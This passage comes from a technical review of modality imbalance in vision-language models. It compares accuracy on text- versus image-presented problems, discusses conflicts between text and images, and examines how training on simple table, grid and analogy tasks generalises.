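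$$\sin 30^\circ = \frac{AC}{AB} = \frac{24}{y}, \qquad y = \frac{24}{0.5} = 48$$

In the "vision-centric" version, the text only tells the model to use the conditions in the image and find y. The trigonometry is the same, but the model now has to read the right angle, the 24 and the 30° from the diagram and match each with the correct part. If it placed the 30° at A instead of B, it would calculate 24 / cos 30°, or about 27.7.

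The diagram is present both times, so the difference in accuracy is what a model loses when the text no longer repeats information in the diagram. Yao and colleagues also call this difference a modality gap, but it is not the text-image gap.

Ten models were tested on PGPS9K, a set of plane geometry problems with fully labelled diagrams, and on MathVerse, which presents each problem in five versions with progressively less text. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested on only 50 samples because of the cost.

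| Accuracy (%) | PGPS9K, text-centric | PGPS9K, vision-centric | Gap | MathVerse, text-centric | MathVerse, vision-centric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24.0 | 18.1 | 5.9 | 35.7 | 28.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.8 | 30.0 | 7.8 | 55.0 | 45.8 | 9.3 |
| MiniCPM-V-4 | 34.7 | 30.2 | 4.5 | 44.4 | 37.2 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.5 | 26.1 | 14.4 | 42.4 | 33.5 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 40.6 | 31.3 | 9.3 | 57.9 | 48.3 | 9.6 |
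| VL-Rethinker-7B | 40.5 | 36.1 | 4.4 | 65.4 | 57.3 | 8.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 52.2 | 39.7 | 12.5 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.7 | 67.0 | 2.7 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 94.0 | 80.0 | 14.0 | 76.7 | 63.3 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0 | 74.0 | 18.0 | 87.0 | 77.8 | 9.2 |

Every model did better with the full text. Yao and colleagues also say that stronger models tend to have larger gaps, but their table provides little evidence for this. Qwen3-VL is the strongest open model on PGPS9K and has the smallest gap on both sets, at about 3 points. Across the eight open models, the correlation between text-centric accuracy and the gap is −0.10 on PGPS9K and 0.15 on MathVerse. Most of the support for the claim comes from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5's 14-point gap on PGPS9K is a difference of seven questions out of 50.

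### Training on complete text and the shortcut explanation

Yao and colleagues also trained two of the models on PGPS9K with reinforcement learning. One run used problems with the full text, and another used the same problems without the duplicated text.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on PGPS9K | Text-centric | Vision-centric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 30.0 | 7.8 |
| Trained with full text | 74.2 | 53.8 | 20.5 |
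| Trained with duplicated text removed | 63.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, with gaps of 5.9, 17.3 and 0.7 points.

Yao and colleagues explain this as a shortcut. The reward depends only on the final answer, so when the text is complete, a model can earn it without reading the diagram. Text is also easier to read for a backbone that learned from text first. Successful attempts therefore mostly strengthen reasoning from text, and training puts little pressure on the model to read diagrams better. Deleting the duplicated text removes the shortcut.

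The results fit this account. Training on full text raised vision-centric accuracy by 24 points and text-centric accuracy by 36. The gap therefore widened, but this does not mean that the training damaged visual reasoning. Removing the duplicated text then raised vision-centric accuracy by only 7 points and lowered text-centric accuracy by 11, so most of the narrowing came from the lower text score. Each model also did best on the kind of prompt it was trained on, which could produce much of the pattern even if no model had learned a shortcut.

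The widening did not carry over to MathVerse either. After a comparable run on full-text PGPS9K problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap fell from 9.3 points to 5.5, because its text-centric accuracy dropped by 5 points. The smaller model's gap fell from 7.0 points to 6.2.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plots of labelled points with questions such as "what is the x-coordinate of the lowest point?" The questions never name the point, so the model has to find it in the image. After training on plots of 8 and 12 points, accuracy on new plots of 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. When the researchers added a caption that answered the training question, and kept the images, reward and amount of training the same, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds. This is good evidence that being able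 to earn the reward from text can stop a model learning to find the answer in the image, at least on plots built for the purpose.

Ye and colleagues also help to explain why vision-centric accuracy can rise when the text is complete. They trained models on Geometry3K, an ordinary geometry dataset, after replacing every image with a grey rectangle. When tested with the real images, the 3-billion-parameter model showed about half the improvement it made by training with images, and the 7-billion-parameter model showed 78% of it. When the images were missing from the test too, the 3-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing, so it was using the images at test time even though it had not learned from images in training. It had evidently improved at something that works with either input, such as geometric reasoning.

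Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, also found that models improved after training with blank or mismatched images. Removing the text instead had no clear advantage over removing the images. The apparent conflict with Yao and colleagues may be due to a difference in what was deleted. Zhang, Peng and colleagues removed the question along with the conditions, so the model often had to work out from the diagram what to solve.

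Some of what looks like visual reasoning may also be guesswork. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports that a model trained with the same reinforcement-learning method as Yao's often reached the right answer without the image, by inventing the values it should have read from it. But reinforcement learning does not always favour text. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that it mainly improved perception in a model that had first had strong fine-tuning on text. Whether a model rewarded for correct answers learns to bypass the image seems to depend on the training problems and on what the model can already do.

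### Questions whose wording gives less away

A question can help a model answer even when it does not repeat what the image shows. For example, a model can guess "yellow" in answer to "What colour is the banana?" without using the picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images with their original questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image. Gemini based three of these on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and wrote the fourth and hardest from the image alone.

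All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal's from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues report that open models score 10% to 16% on the image-only questions and proprietary models 27% to 38%. But Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, has the best score, 42.0%, and the top score in the "proprietary" range comes from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is also open.

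The drop is weak evidence of text reliance because the new questions differ from the originals in more than how much they reveal. They are about other things in the image and are harder, with a rated difficulty of 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals. Human reviewers also corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers for the hardest set, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three sets.

In their most useful test, Singla and colleagues removed the images, and six open models answered only 1% to 9% of the questions correctly. Even on the original questions, accuracy fell from 40–69% with the images to 5–9% without them. The models are very unlikely to have been guessing from the wording when they had the images, so their errors on the harder questions are more likely to come from misreading the image or reasoning badly about it.

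### Contradictions between text and image

A contradiction forces the two inputs apart. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models a question, an image and a passage that supported a wrong answer, along with a warning that the text might contain errors. They considered only the cases where a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone. Among its answers that matched either one, the text preference ratio is the share that matched the text:

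$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}} + p_{\text{image}}}$$

| Text preference with false text (%) | Everyday photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Website brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |

Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text", which describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B much better than Claude Sonnet. The ratio of answers that follow the text leaves out answers that match neither input. On photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in only 29% of the counted conflicts, yet false text cut its accuracy from 85.5% to 50.8%. Telling the model to focus on the image hardly helped, as its average ratio was 14.2% with that instruction and 16.8% when told to focus on the text.

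Other models favour the image. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog captioned "a photo of a cat", and asked models to report either the picture or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked for the caption, because they tended to report the picture. Most earlier tests asked only about the image, so they could not have revealed this.

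The preference can also change with the task. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) found that models favoured text on simple queries and moved towards images as the queries became more complex. Depending on the model and task, the balance ranged from 57 points in favour of the image to 74 in favour of the text. LLaVA-OneVision favoured pictures over captions in Hua and colleagues' test, but in *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) its answers matched the text in 55% of cases where the two conflicted and the image in 33%.

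The order of the inputs also affects which one a model follows. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* pairs passages of text with images of conflicting passages and scores models from −100 (always follows the text) to 100 (always follows the image). On one dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored −69 when the image came first and 74 when the text came first. Eight of the 13 models reversed their preference when the order changed. They generally favoured whichever source came last, whereas Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 followed the text more when it came first. In a test with a fixed order, an effect of position can therefore look like a preference for text, as *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) also warns.

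### Noticing the contradiction, and attention

Pointing out the contradiction is often a good response to contradictory input. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) measured how often models do this. It used 500 questions about photographs to build conflicts between two texts, two images, or a text and an image. Models detected as many as 90% of conflicts within one modality, but as few as 3% of those between a text and an image. They detected image-image conflicts about as often as text-text conflicts, so poor perception alone does not explain the low rate for text-image conflicts. Instructing the models to report conflicts raised the detection rates but did not change the pattern.

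Wu, Kale and Raghunathan trace the problem to attention, the mechanism by which each token in a transformer draws on earlier ones. An attention head gives every earlier token $j$ a weight $w_j$ and adds up their vectors $v_j$ in those proportions. The sum can be split by source, so that the contribution of the image tokens $I$ is

$$u_I = \sum_{j \in I} w_j W_O v_j$$

where $W_O$ is a learned matrix that formats the head's output. In LLaVA-NeXT, the text contribution was larger on average than the image contribution.

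To find out whether this mattered, they added a constant $\epsilon$ to the image tokens' attention scores before the model turned the scores into weights. This multiplies the weight of each image token, relative to each text token, by $e^{\epsilon}$ (about 2.7 when $\epsilon = 1$). Detection of conflicts between text and image improved by 18 points, but the same kind of adjustment added only 1 and 2 points on two benchmarks of ordinary visual reasoning. Attention therefore affects whether the model detects conflicts, but this experiment gives little reason to think that it causes most failures of visual reasoning. Text-only models had similar trouble with conflicts between English and Chinese passages, so the imbalance is not peculiar to images.

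The size of the imbalance depends on whether attention is measured per token or in total. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average text token received 33 times as much attention as the average image token. Image tokens still received 54% of the total attention because there were so many of them. Many may be redundant, since LLaVA-1.5-7B kept its accuracy after the researchers removed 90% of its image tokens, provided they chose which ones to remove.

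Wu, Tang and colleagues also sorted problems by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention favoured text. In the fifth of problems where attention favoured text most, accuracy was 30% with the image and 10% without it. In the fifth where it favoured text least, the image did not help. They conclude that the model attends least to images on the problems that most require them. But the model must have been using the image to gain 20 points, so low attention per token is a poor guide to how much an image contributes.

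### When following the text makes sense

A passage usually states its answer outright, while an image has to be interpreted. A model that weighed both fairly might still follow the text more often because it is clearer. Pan and colleagues tested this by blurring the images given to Qwen3-VL.

| Qwen3-VL (%) | No blur | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the image alone | 85.4 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 65.1 |
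| Follows the image in a conflict | 47.3 | 40.0 | 14.1 | 3.2 |
| Follows the text in a conflict | 42.2 | 49.3 | 74.0 | 84.7 |

Medium blur lowered image-only accuracy by 8 points but made the model follow the image less than a third as often. A moderate change in image clarity can therefore look like a complete change in which input the model relies on. In a related result, *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that models stop correcting a false count in the prompt as the number of objects in the image grows.

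Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, separate clarity from preference by measuring how uncertain a model is when it has only one input. They use entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it over several. With $H_t$ for the entropy from text and $H_v$ for the entropy from the image, the relative uncertainty is

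$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

If the model's uncertainty is 0.2 with the text and 0.6 with the image, $\Delta H$ is −1, so the model is more certain from the text. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as $\Delta H$ rose. They differed in the value of $\Delta H$ at which they followed each input equally often. For the Qwen models this value was below zero, so the text had to be clearer than the image to have equal influence. The LLaVA models were neutral or leaned towards text.

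Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turn this idea into a formula that predicts individual answers:

$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds that the model prefers the text's answer to the image's, and $\pi_0$ is its preference from the question alone. The shifts that the text and the image each cause on their own are $e_T$ and $e_V$, and the two $\beta$ values are the weights the model gives these shifts when it has both inputs. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in four models' preferences on held-out combinations of noisy text and blurred images. It did much better than a rule that follows whichever input gives the more confident answer.

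With clean inputs, the text shifted preferences 1.4 to 3.8 times as strongly as the image. On photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text 0.675 times the weight it gave images, but the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong as the image evidence. The text therefore had about 1.9 times the image's influence (0.675 × 2.88), and the model leaned towards the text. On documents, where the image evidence was relatively stronger, the two influences were almost equal and the model leaned towards the image.

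This makes "blind faith" a poor description of at least some models, but it does not show that following the text is wise. The formula measures how strongly an input affects the model, which may not match how reliable the input is. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) finds that models often favour a modality other than the one they are best at. In Deng and colleagues' test, several models still followed the text most of the time after being warned that it might be wrong.

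A model that follows the text may still be able to use the image. The four models Pan and colleagues tested were right 83% to 87% of the time from the image alone, but followed it in only 30% to 47% of conflicts. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) finds that when models wrongly followed the text, the image's answer was ahead on average in the early and middle layers and lost its lead only in the late ones. But most of these conflicts concern a single fact, such as the colour of an object or the name of an animal, so a model could follow the image every time and still fail a problem that requires several steps of reasoning from it.

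## Training on simple examples: where text generalises and images do not

Park and colleagues trained their model on new tasks, using text in some runs and images in others, and then tested it on harder versions of the same tasks.

### The same problem in two formats

In their notation, a task is a function $f$ that maps a problem $x$ to its answer $f(x)$. Every problem has a text version $x^{(t)}$ and an image version $x^{(i)}$. One script generates both, along with a chain of thought $CoT(x)$ and the answer. Both versions share the same chain of thought, so neither has the advantage of a better explanation.

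The paper's model is Eagle-X2-Llama3-8B, a Llama-based VLM with two image encoders, CLIP-448 and ConvNeXt. Each run fine-tunes all of the model's weights on one of five types of supervision.

| Supervision | Input | Output, all of which counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Text | $x^{(t)}$ | $CoT(x)$, $f(x)$ |
| Image | $x^{(i)}$ | $CoT(x)$, $f(x)$ |
| Image-via-Text | $x^{(i)}$ | $P_{convert}$, $x^{(t)}$, $CoT(x)$, $f(x)$ |
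| Text+Image | Equal mix of Text and Image examples | As for each type |
| Mix | Equal mix of Text, Image and Image-via-Text examples | As for each type |

Here $P_{convert}$ is a short fixed sentence such as "Convert the provided image to text". In an Image-via-Text example, the model learns to write this sentence, then the text version of the problem, and then the solution. Mistakes in the text version raise the loss, whereas in a Text example the text version is part of the input and the loss ignores it. Only Image-via-Text examples therefore directly train the model to write out what an image contains.

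### Reading consecutive cells of a table

The simplest task, reading out a table row by row from a start cell to an end cell, is called Consecutive Table Readout. Here is a small example:

| | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 3 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Beta | 8 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Gamma | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Suppose the start is Alpha's July figure and the end is Gamma's May figure. The path runs rightward to the end of Alpha's row, then left to right across all of Beta's row, and then to the first cell of Gamma's row. The correct list is 0, 5, 8, 2, 9, 4, 1. If the start and end swap places, the path runs right to left and upwards, giving the same numbers in reverse.

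Each line of the chain of thought covers one cell and includes its row and column names. The first line here would be "1, 3, Alpha, July, 0" and the third would be "2, 1, Beta, May, 8". The final answer also adds up the numbers, giving 29.

This path has 7 cells, so it would be a SIMPLE example (5 to 10 cells). This task also has a MEDIUM level (15 to 20 cells) between SIMPLE and HARD (25 to 30 cells).

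A response is correct only if it lists every number in the right order. Park and colleagues extract the list from both the chain of thought and the final answer and report the better score. On this task, the chain of thought scored higher for long paths, so the published scores measure whether the model read the cells correctly as it went along, not whether it could repeat them in its final answer.

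The 80% score on HARD text came after training on 80,000 SIMPLE text examples. Park and colleagues treat the 60-point difference between this and the 20% score on HARD images as a measure of modality imbalance. It compares how well training on SIMPLE examples generalises to HARD ones in text and in images. The two scores come from separately trained models, so the difference is not quite the same as the text-image gap from the paired tests.

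A constant rate of misreading high enough to produce the 20% score would also cause errors on more than a third of 8-cell paths. On Table Readout, a related task with winding paths, the trained models were almost perfect on SIMPLE examples. If they are also almost perfect on SIMPLE examples here, something other than a constant rate of misreading must cause the failure on long paths.

### Connecting the image to the text

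Since the model generalises well from text, Park and colleagues looked for ways to pass that ability on to images. The most obvious option is Text+Image supervision, which trains the model on the same tables as code and as pictures, with the same solutions. This might teach the model to treat the two formats as equivalent, but because no single example contains both, the model can also do well in training by learning a separate procedure for each. In that case, only the procedure for code may work on longer paths.

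Image-via-Text supervision explicitly connects images to text by training the model to write out the table's code before solving the problem. Once the code is in its context, the model can treat a HARD image as a HARD text problem, though it must first produce a long transcription. With 160,000 training examples, Image-via-Text did much better on HARD images than Text+Image.

The disadvantage is that responses are longer, because the model has to write out every cell of the table, including those not on the path, before it begins the solution. In the small example above, it would copy all 12 values and the headings to read out 7 numbers. On HARD images, these responses were about three times as long as direct solutions.

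Mix supervision aims to keep the accuracy of Image-via-Text without its long responses. A third of its examples teach the model to transcribe the image first, a third teach it to answer directly from the image, and a third are text problems. After this training, the model solves image problems directly and keeps most of that accuracy. On MEDIUM images, it almost matches the accuracy of Text supervision on MEDIUM text. A gap remains on HARD images, but a short text-only warm-up before the main training closes it.

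Mix differs from Text+Image only in adding transcription examples. For the same total number of examples, a third of Mix is direct image solutions, compared with half of Text+Image, yet Mix still does better at solving images directly. Practice at transcription evidently improves performance even when the model doesn't transcribe.

### Controlling for repetition

The different types of supervision are hard to compare fairly because a problem can appear in one, two or three forms, and a run can pass through its data more than once. The total number of training examples is

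$$N = \text{passes} \times \text{distinct problems} \times \text{forms per problem}$$

For a total of 120,000 examples, the settings in the main comparison work out as follows.

| Supervision | Distinct problems | Forms per problem | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Image | 40,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Text+Image | 40,000 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Image-via-Text | 40,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Mix | 40,000 | 3 | 1 |

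The last three types use the same number of distinct problems, so more varied tables do not explain why Mix beats Text+Image. Text has more distinct problems than Image in this comparison, which could give it an advantage, so Park and colleagues also compared Text, Image and Mix at equal numbers of distinct problems, and their conclusions held.

The researchers chose the number of training passes for Text and Image by testing several. With 40,000 distinct problems, accuracy on HARD text peaked after two passes and then dropped sharply, while accuracy on HARD images rose slightly from the second pass to the third. Each format's reported score therefore appears close to its best, and the low image score is not a result of stopping too early. But the sharp drop shows that generalisation from text is fragile, since one more pass on the same text would have made the difference between text and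 images much smaller.

### Visual puzzles with new combinations

Consecutive Table Readout tests longer paths. Park and colleagues tested new combinations of familiar ideas with Pattern-Heldout Visual Analogy, an easier variant of the Visual Analogy puzzles. Each puzzle shows two complete rows as examples, and the model chooses one of four pictures to complete the third. In this variant, the same relation governs the same attribute in all three rows. Every HARD puzzle uses one of eight pairs of relation and attribute, such as OR with line colour or AND with shape type, that never govern a SIMPLE puzzle.

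The model must name the patterns correctly as well as choose the right picture, so guessing among the four options earns almost nothing.

| Accuracy on HARD puzzles (%) | 30,000 examples | 60,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text supervision, tested on text | – | 37.2 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Image supervision, tested on images | – | 27.0 | 35.6 | 34.0 |
| Mix, tested on text | 31.2 | 42.4 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
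| Mix, tested on images | 24.6 | 35.0 | 41.0 | 39.6 |

The paper's prose does not match these results. It states that Text supervision reaches 49% with 240,000 examples and that Image supervision never exceeds 32%. In the results, Text reaches 45.6% and Image 35.6%, and 49.0% is the score for Mix with half as much data. The gap between the best Text and Image scores is 10 points, not 17. With 120,000 examples, Image supervision scored 3 points higher than Text.

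These puzzles offer much weaker evidence of an advantage for text than the tables do. The scores also rise and fall by several points as the amount of data grows, so differences of that size may be partly chance. Mix supervision beat Image supervision on images at all three data sizes where both have results, by 8.0, 5.4 and 5.6 points. That consistency is some evidence that Mix helps, though the improvement is modest.

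Part of the remaining difference may come from what the text contains. The text version of a puzzle lists the attributes in each panel, such as the types of shape and their colours, so a model does not have to recognise any shapes before it looks for the pattern.

Training on only one format did not help with the other. Models trained with Text supervision scored 0.0% on HARD images at every size, and models trained with Image supervision scored 0.0% on HARD text. Strict scoring may hide partly correct responses, but these results support the idea that a model can learn separate procedures for the two formats.

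### Digits, colours and solution steps

When the table images showed ordinary digits, the model often confused 7 with 9 and 0 with 8. Park and colleagues replaced the digits with English words, such as SEVEN and NINE, which greatly improved the model's reading. The 60-point difference remains even after this change made the images easier to read.

The colour that highlights the cells matters even more. On paths of 15 to 20 cells, accuracy after Image supervision ranged from 30% to 70% depending on the colour, though the facts in the table and the reasoning were identical. The colours tried included purple and yellow. If errors at each cell are independent, a difference of less than 5 percentage points in accuracy per cell would produce that gap on an 18-cell path, so colour could cause it by slightly changing how reliably the model picks out highlighted cells.

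The 40-point range on MEDIUM paths suggests that a different colour might have given a noticeably larger or smaller difference than 60 points on HARD ones, though the range on HARD paths could differ. The 60-point figure is therefore hard to treat as a general measure of how much worse models learn from images. It is more certain that text generalised better on this task than by how much.

The form of the solution also affects how well the model learns from images. In an early version, the chain of thought contained only the numbers on the path, and models trained on images did poorly. They did substantially better when each step also gave the row and column numbers and names, probably because the longer steps record the model's position. After writing "row 2, column 4", the model can work out from the text alone that the next cell is row 3, column 1, and then look for that cell in the image.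 With only the numbers on the path, it has to work out its position from the values it has already read, even though the same value can appear in many cells.

### Reading or reasoning?

The 60-point difference could come from misreading the images, reasoning about them less well, or both. The experiment does not measure these separately, but several results help narrow down the explanation.

Results from Table Readout suggest that a vision-language model can read large tables accurately. Park and colleagues prompted one model, trained with Mix and additional HARD text examples, to transcribe 500 HARD images before solving them. It transcribed 99.2% of the tables correctly and solved 96.6% of the problems, compared with 73.2% when it answered directly. The image encoders had therefore captured enough information, and many of the model's errors when answering directly came from how it used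 that information. But this model had practised transcription, so one trained only with Image supervision might read the same tables less accurately.

Reading a dense image in order can also be a serious difficulty in itself. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a square grid of coloured cells and a key that assigned a number to each colour. The models only had to write out the grid as numbers.

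| Grid with three colours | GPT-5-mini, whole grid correct | GPT-5-mini, cells correct | Gemini 3 Flash, whole grid correct | Gemini 3 Flash, cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 9 × 9 | 0.0% | 65.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| 12 × 12 | 0.0% | 41.5% | 69.7% | 99.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 87.8% |

Accumulated small errors do not explain GPT-5-mini's collapse. At 99.9% accuracy per cell, it would get about 92% of the 9 × 9 grids completely right, but it got none. On the 20 × 20 grids, it got about 33% of cells right, which is the rate expected from guessing among three colours.

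Zhang and colleagues tested whether the image encoders of two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, captured the contents of the grids. For each model, they trained a small separate network, called a probe, to recover the grid from the encoder's output. The probes recovered every cell of 32 × 32 grids, but neither full model could write out a single 9 × 9 grid without error. The full models' accuracy mostly fell towards the right and bottom of the grid, which suggests that they lost track of their position as the output grew longer.

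Unlike Park and colleagues' models, the models in this test had no training on the task, and a grid of colours has no row or column names to help a model keep its place. Still, the failure looks similar, and the task requires no reasoning beyond following the order of the cells.

Consecutive Table Readout requires little more than reading table cells in order, because a fixed rule determines the next cell and the scoring ignores the sum at the end. The 60-point difference is therefore best explained by models failing to keep reading an image in order over longer sequences than they were trained on. It provides little direct evidence about whether models are worse at logic or arithmetic when the input is an image.

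The text version also makes this particular task easier. In LaTeX, the first two rows of the example table would be `Alpha & 3 & 7 & 0 & 5 \\` and `Beta & 8 & 2 & 9 & 4 \\`. When a path runs downwards, the numbers to read out are already in the right order in the code, with only separators and row names between them, so the model can nearly copy a continuous stretch of its input. From an image, it has to move from the right edge of one row to the left edge of the next. On Table Readout, where winding paths visit cells that are far apart in the code, models trained on SIMPLE text did not generalise well either.

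### Processing the whole image at once

Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026), in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, also stress that text arrives as an ordered series of symbols, while a model has to gather the relevant parts of an image itself. They argue that models fail on longer visual problems because they process the whole image at once, which lets them learn shortcuts that work only for the number of objects seen in training.

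The tasks use images of scattered switches. In Visual Parity, the model decides whether the number of pressed switches is odd or even. In State Machine, arrows connect the switches in order, and the model keeps a count that wraps around after three values. An unpressed switch moves the count one step, and a pressed switch reverses the direction of later steps. Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on images with 2 to 10 switches, with solutions that described where to look for each switch. It was highly accurate on new images in that range, but its accuracy fell sharply with 11 to 20 switches.

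A much smaller model kept high accuracy on the longer problems. At each step, it receives one small patch of the image in detail and a blurred version of the surroundings, updates an internal memory, and selects the next patch. When the researchers gave the same kind of network the whole image, its accuracy on longer Visual Parity problems declined, even when it also received the detailed patches. The memory alone was therefore not enough to maintain accuracy, and restricting the view helped.

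This is good evidence that the way a model takes in an image affects how far it generalises from its training, but it is less clear that this explains the difference between text and images. As Madan and colleagues note, transformers trained on text also fail to extend parity to longer sequences, so Qwen's decline on Visual Parity may not be due to the use of images. The small model also learned from demonstrations of where to move its view at every step and is built for this kind of search, whereas a VLM has to handle many other tasks.

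The researchers also tested commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Some errors came from missed switches or misread arrows. In others, the models seemed to have the right visual information but lost track of the state while reasoning.

### Does text have to generalise first?

Park and colleagues argue that Mix succeeds because the model generalises from text and practice at transcription extends this ability to images. Their replication with two Qwen2.5-VL models makes this explanation less certain. Neither model could solve HARD text on Consecutive Table Readout, even when the training data included HARD text, so the researchers used the MEDIUM level instead.

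| Accuracy (%) after 30,000 SIMPLE examples | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text supervision, tested on text | 3 | 1 |
| Image, tested on MEDIUM images | 0 | 0 |
| Text+Image, tested on MEDIUM images | 1 | 4 |
| Image-via-Text, tested on MEDIUM images | 1 | 36 |
| Mix, tested on MEDIUM images | 1 | 52 |

Neither model generalised from text, so the central contrast between 80% and 20% did not reappear. Park and colleagues respond that different models can generalise on different tasks, which is reasonable but limits the claim. Text had an advantage for Eagle-X2-Llama3-8B with a suitable number of passes through the data, but it does not have one automatically.

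Training settings may explain some of the failure. Qwen's developers had not published their training settings, so the Qwen runs used settings close to those for the Llama-based model. On two other tasks, the same learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, often broke the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers had to lower the rate for those tasks, but they did not lower it for Consecutive Table Readout.

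The most surprising result is that the 7-billion-parameter model solved 52% of the longer image problems after Mix supervision, even though it could not extend what it learned from text alone. This is hard to explain if Mix only transfers an ability that the model already has in text, because the model had almost no such ability to transfer.

One possible explanation is that transcription is itself practice at this task. To write out a table as code, the model must read every cell from the image, row by row, and most tables have more cells than the 10 in the longest SIMPLE path. An Image-via-Text example would therefore contain a long readout even though its path is short. This fits the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which did well with both types of supervision that include transcription and failed with the others. It would also help explain the results for the Llama-based model.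 Training models to transcribe tables column by column could test this idea, since they would still learn to convert images to text but would not practise reading along the rows.

Another possibility is that Mix also improved the model's generalisation from text. The 1% score comes from a model trained only on text. On the visual puzzles, Mix did better than Text supervision on HARD text with 60,000 and 120,000 examples, but not with 240,000.

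*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) provides separate evidence that training on images can improve performance on text. The researchers trained small models on a retrieval task in text, continued training them on the same task with images only, then tested them on text with more objects than in training. Accuracy on these longer text problems averaged 69.5% over 12 runs (four random starting points for each of three image encoders). Image inputs are long, so the models might have improved only because they got used to longer inputs. To check this, the researchers used noise to give text-trained models practice over a longer range of positions, and accuracy reached only 57.5%. On this task, training on images helped the models generalise in text by more than practice with longer inputs can explain.

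## Training on simple examples: harder tasks and transfer from text to images

On Consecutive Table Readout, the model could apply what it had learned from text to longer paths, and training transferred much of that ability to images. Park and colleagues' three main tasks are harder. A model trained only on SIMPLE examples fails the HARD ones in both text and images, so it has little text ability to transfer. The researchers therefore trained the model to solve HARD problems as text and tested whether it could then solve HARD problems as images.

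### The three tasks

| Task | What the model does | SIMPLE | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table Readout | Reads the numbers along a highlighted path | 1 to 4 straight segments in a spiral or back-and-forth pattern, 12 cells on average | More than 4 segments that combine these patterns, 35 cells on average |
| Grid Navigation | Finds a route that collects every object and avoids obstacles | 1 or 2 objects, 1 type of obstacle, 10 to 25 search steps | 2 to 5 objects, 3 to 5 types of obstacle, 26 to 60 search steps |
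| Visual Analogy | Finds the rule in two rows of pictures and applies it to a third | The rule governs the same attribute in every row, in a pairing seen in training | The attribute changes between rows, and the pairings are new |

Tables and grids have 8 to 12 rows and columns at both levels, so HARD images are no larger than SIMPLE ones. In Table Readout, yellow highlighting marks the path in the image, and an asterisk after each number on the path marks it in the LaTeX version. The model has to find the next highlighted neighbour at every step because, unlike in Consecutive Table Readout, no fixed rule gives the next cell.

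The chain of thought for Grid Navigation is a depth-first search. At each cell, the model checks whether neighbouring cells are free, blocked or already visited. It first tries the move that brings it closer to the nearest uncollected object, or to the destination once it has them all, and it backtracks when it has no moves left. A program then simulates the final list of moves, so any valid route counts as correct.

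Visual Analogy uses four relations. AND keeps the values that appear in both of the first two pictures in a row, OR keeps every value that appears in either, and XOR keeps those that appear in only one. In a progression, a value rises or falls from picture to picture. Suppose that training never paired AND with the type of shape or the type of line. A HARD puzzle could then look like this:

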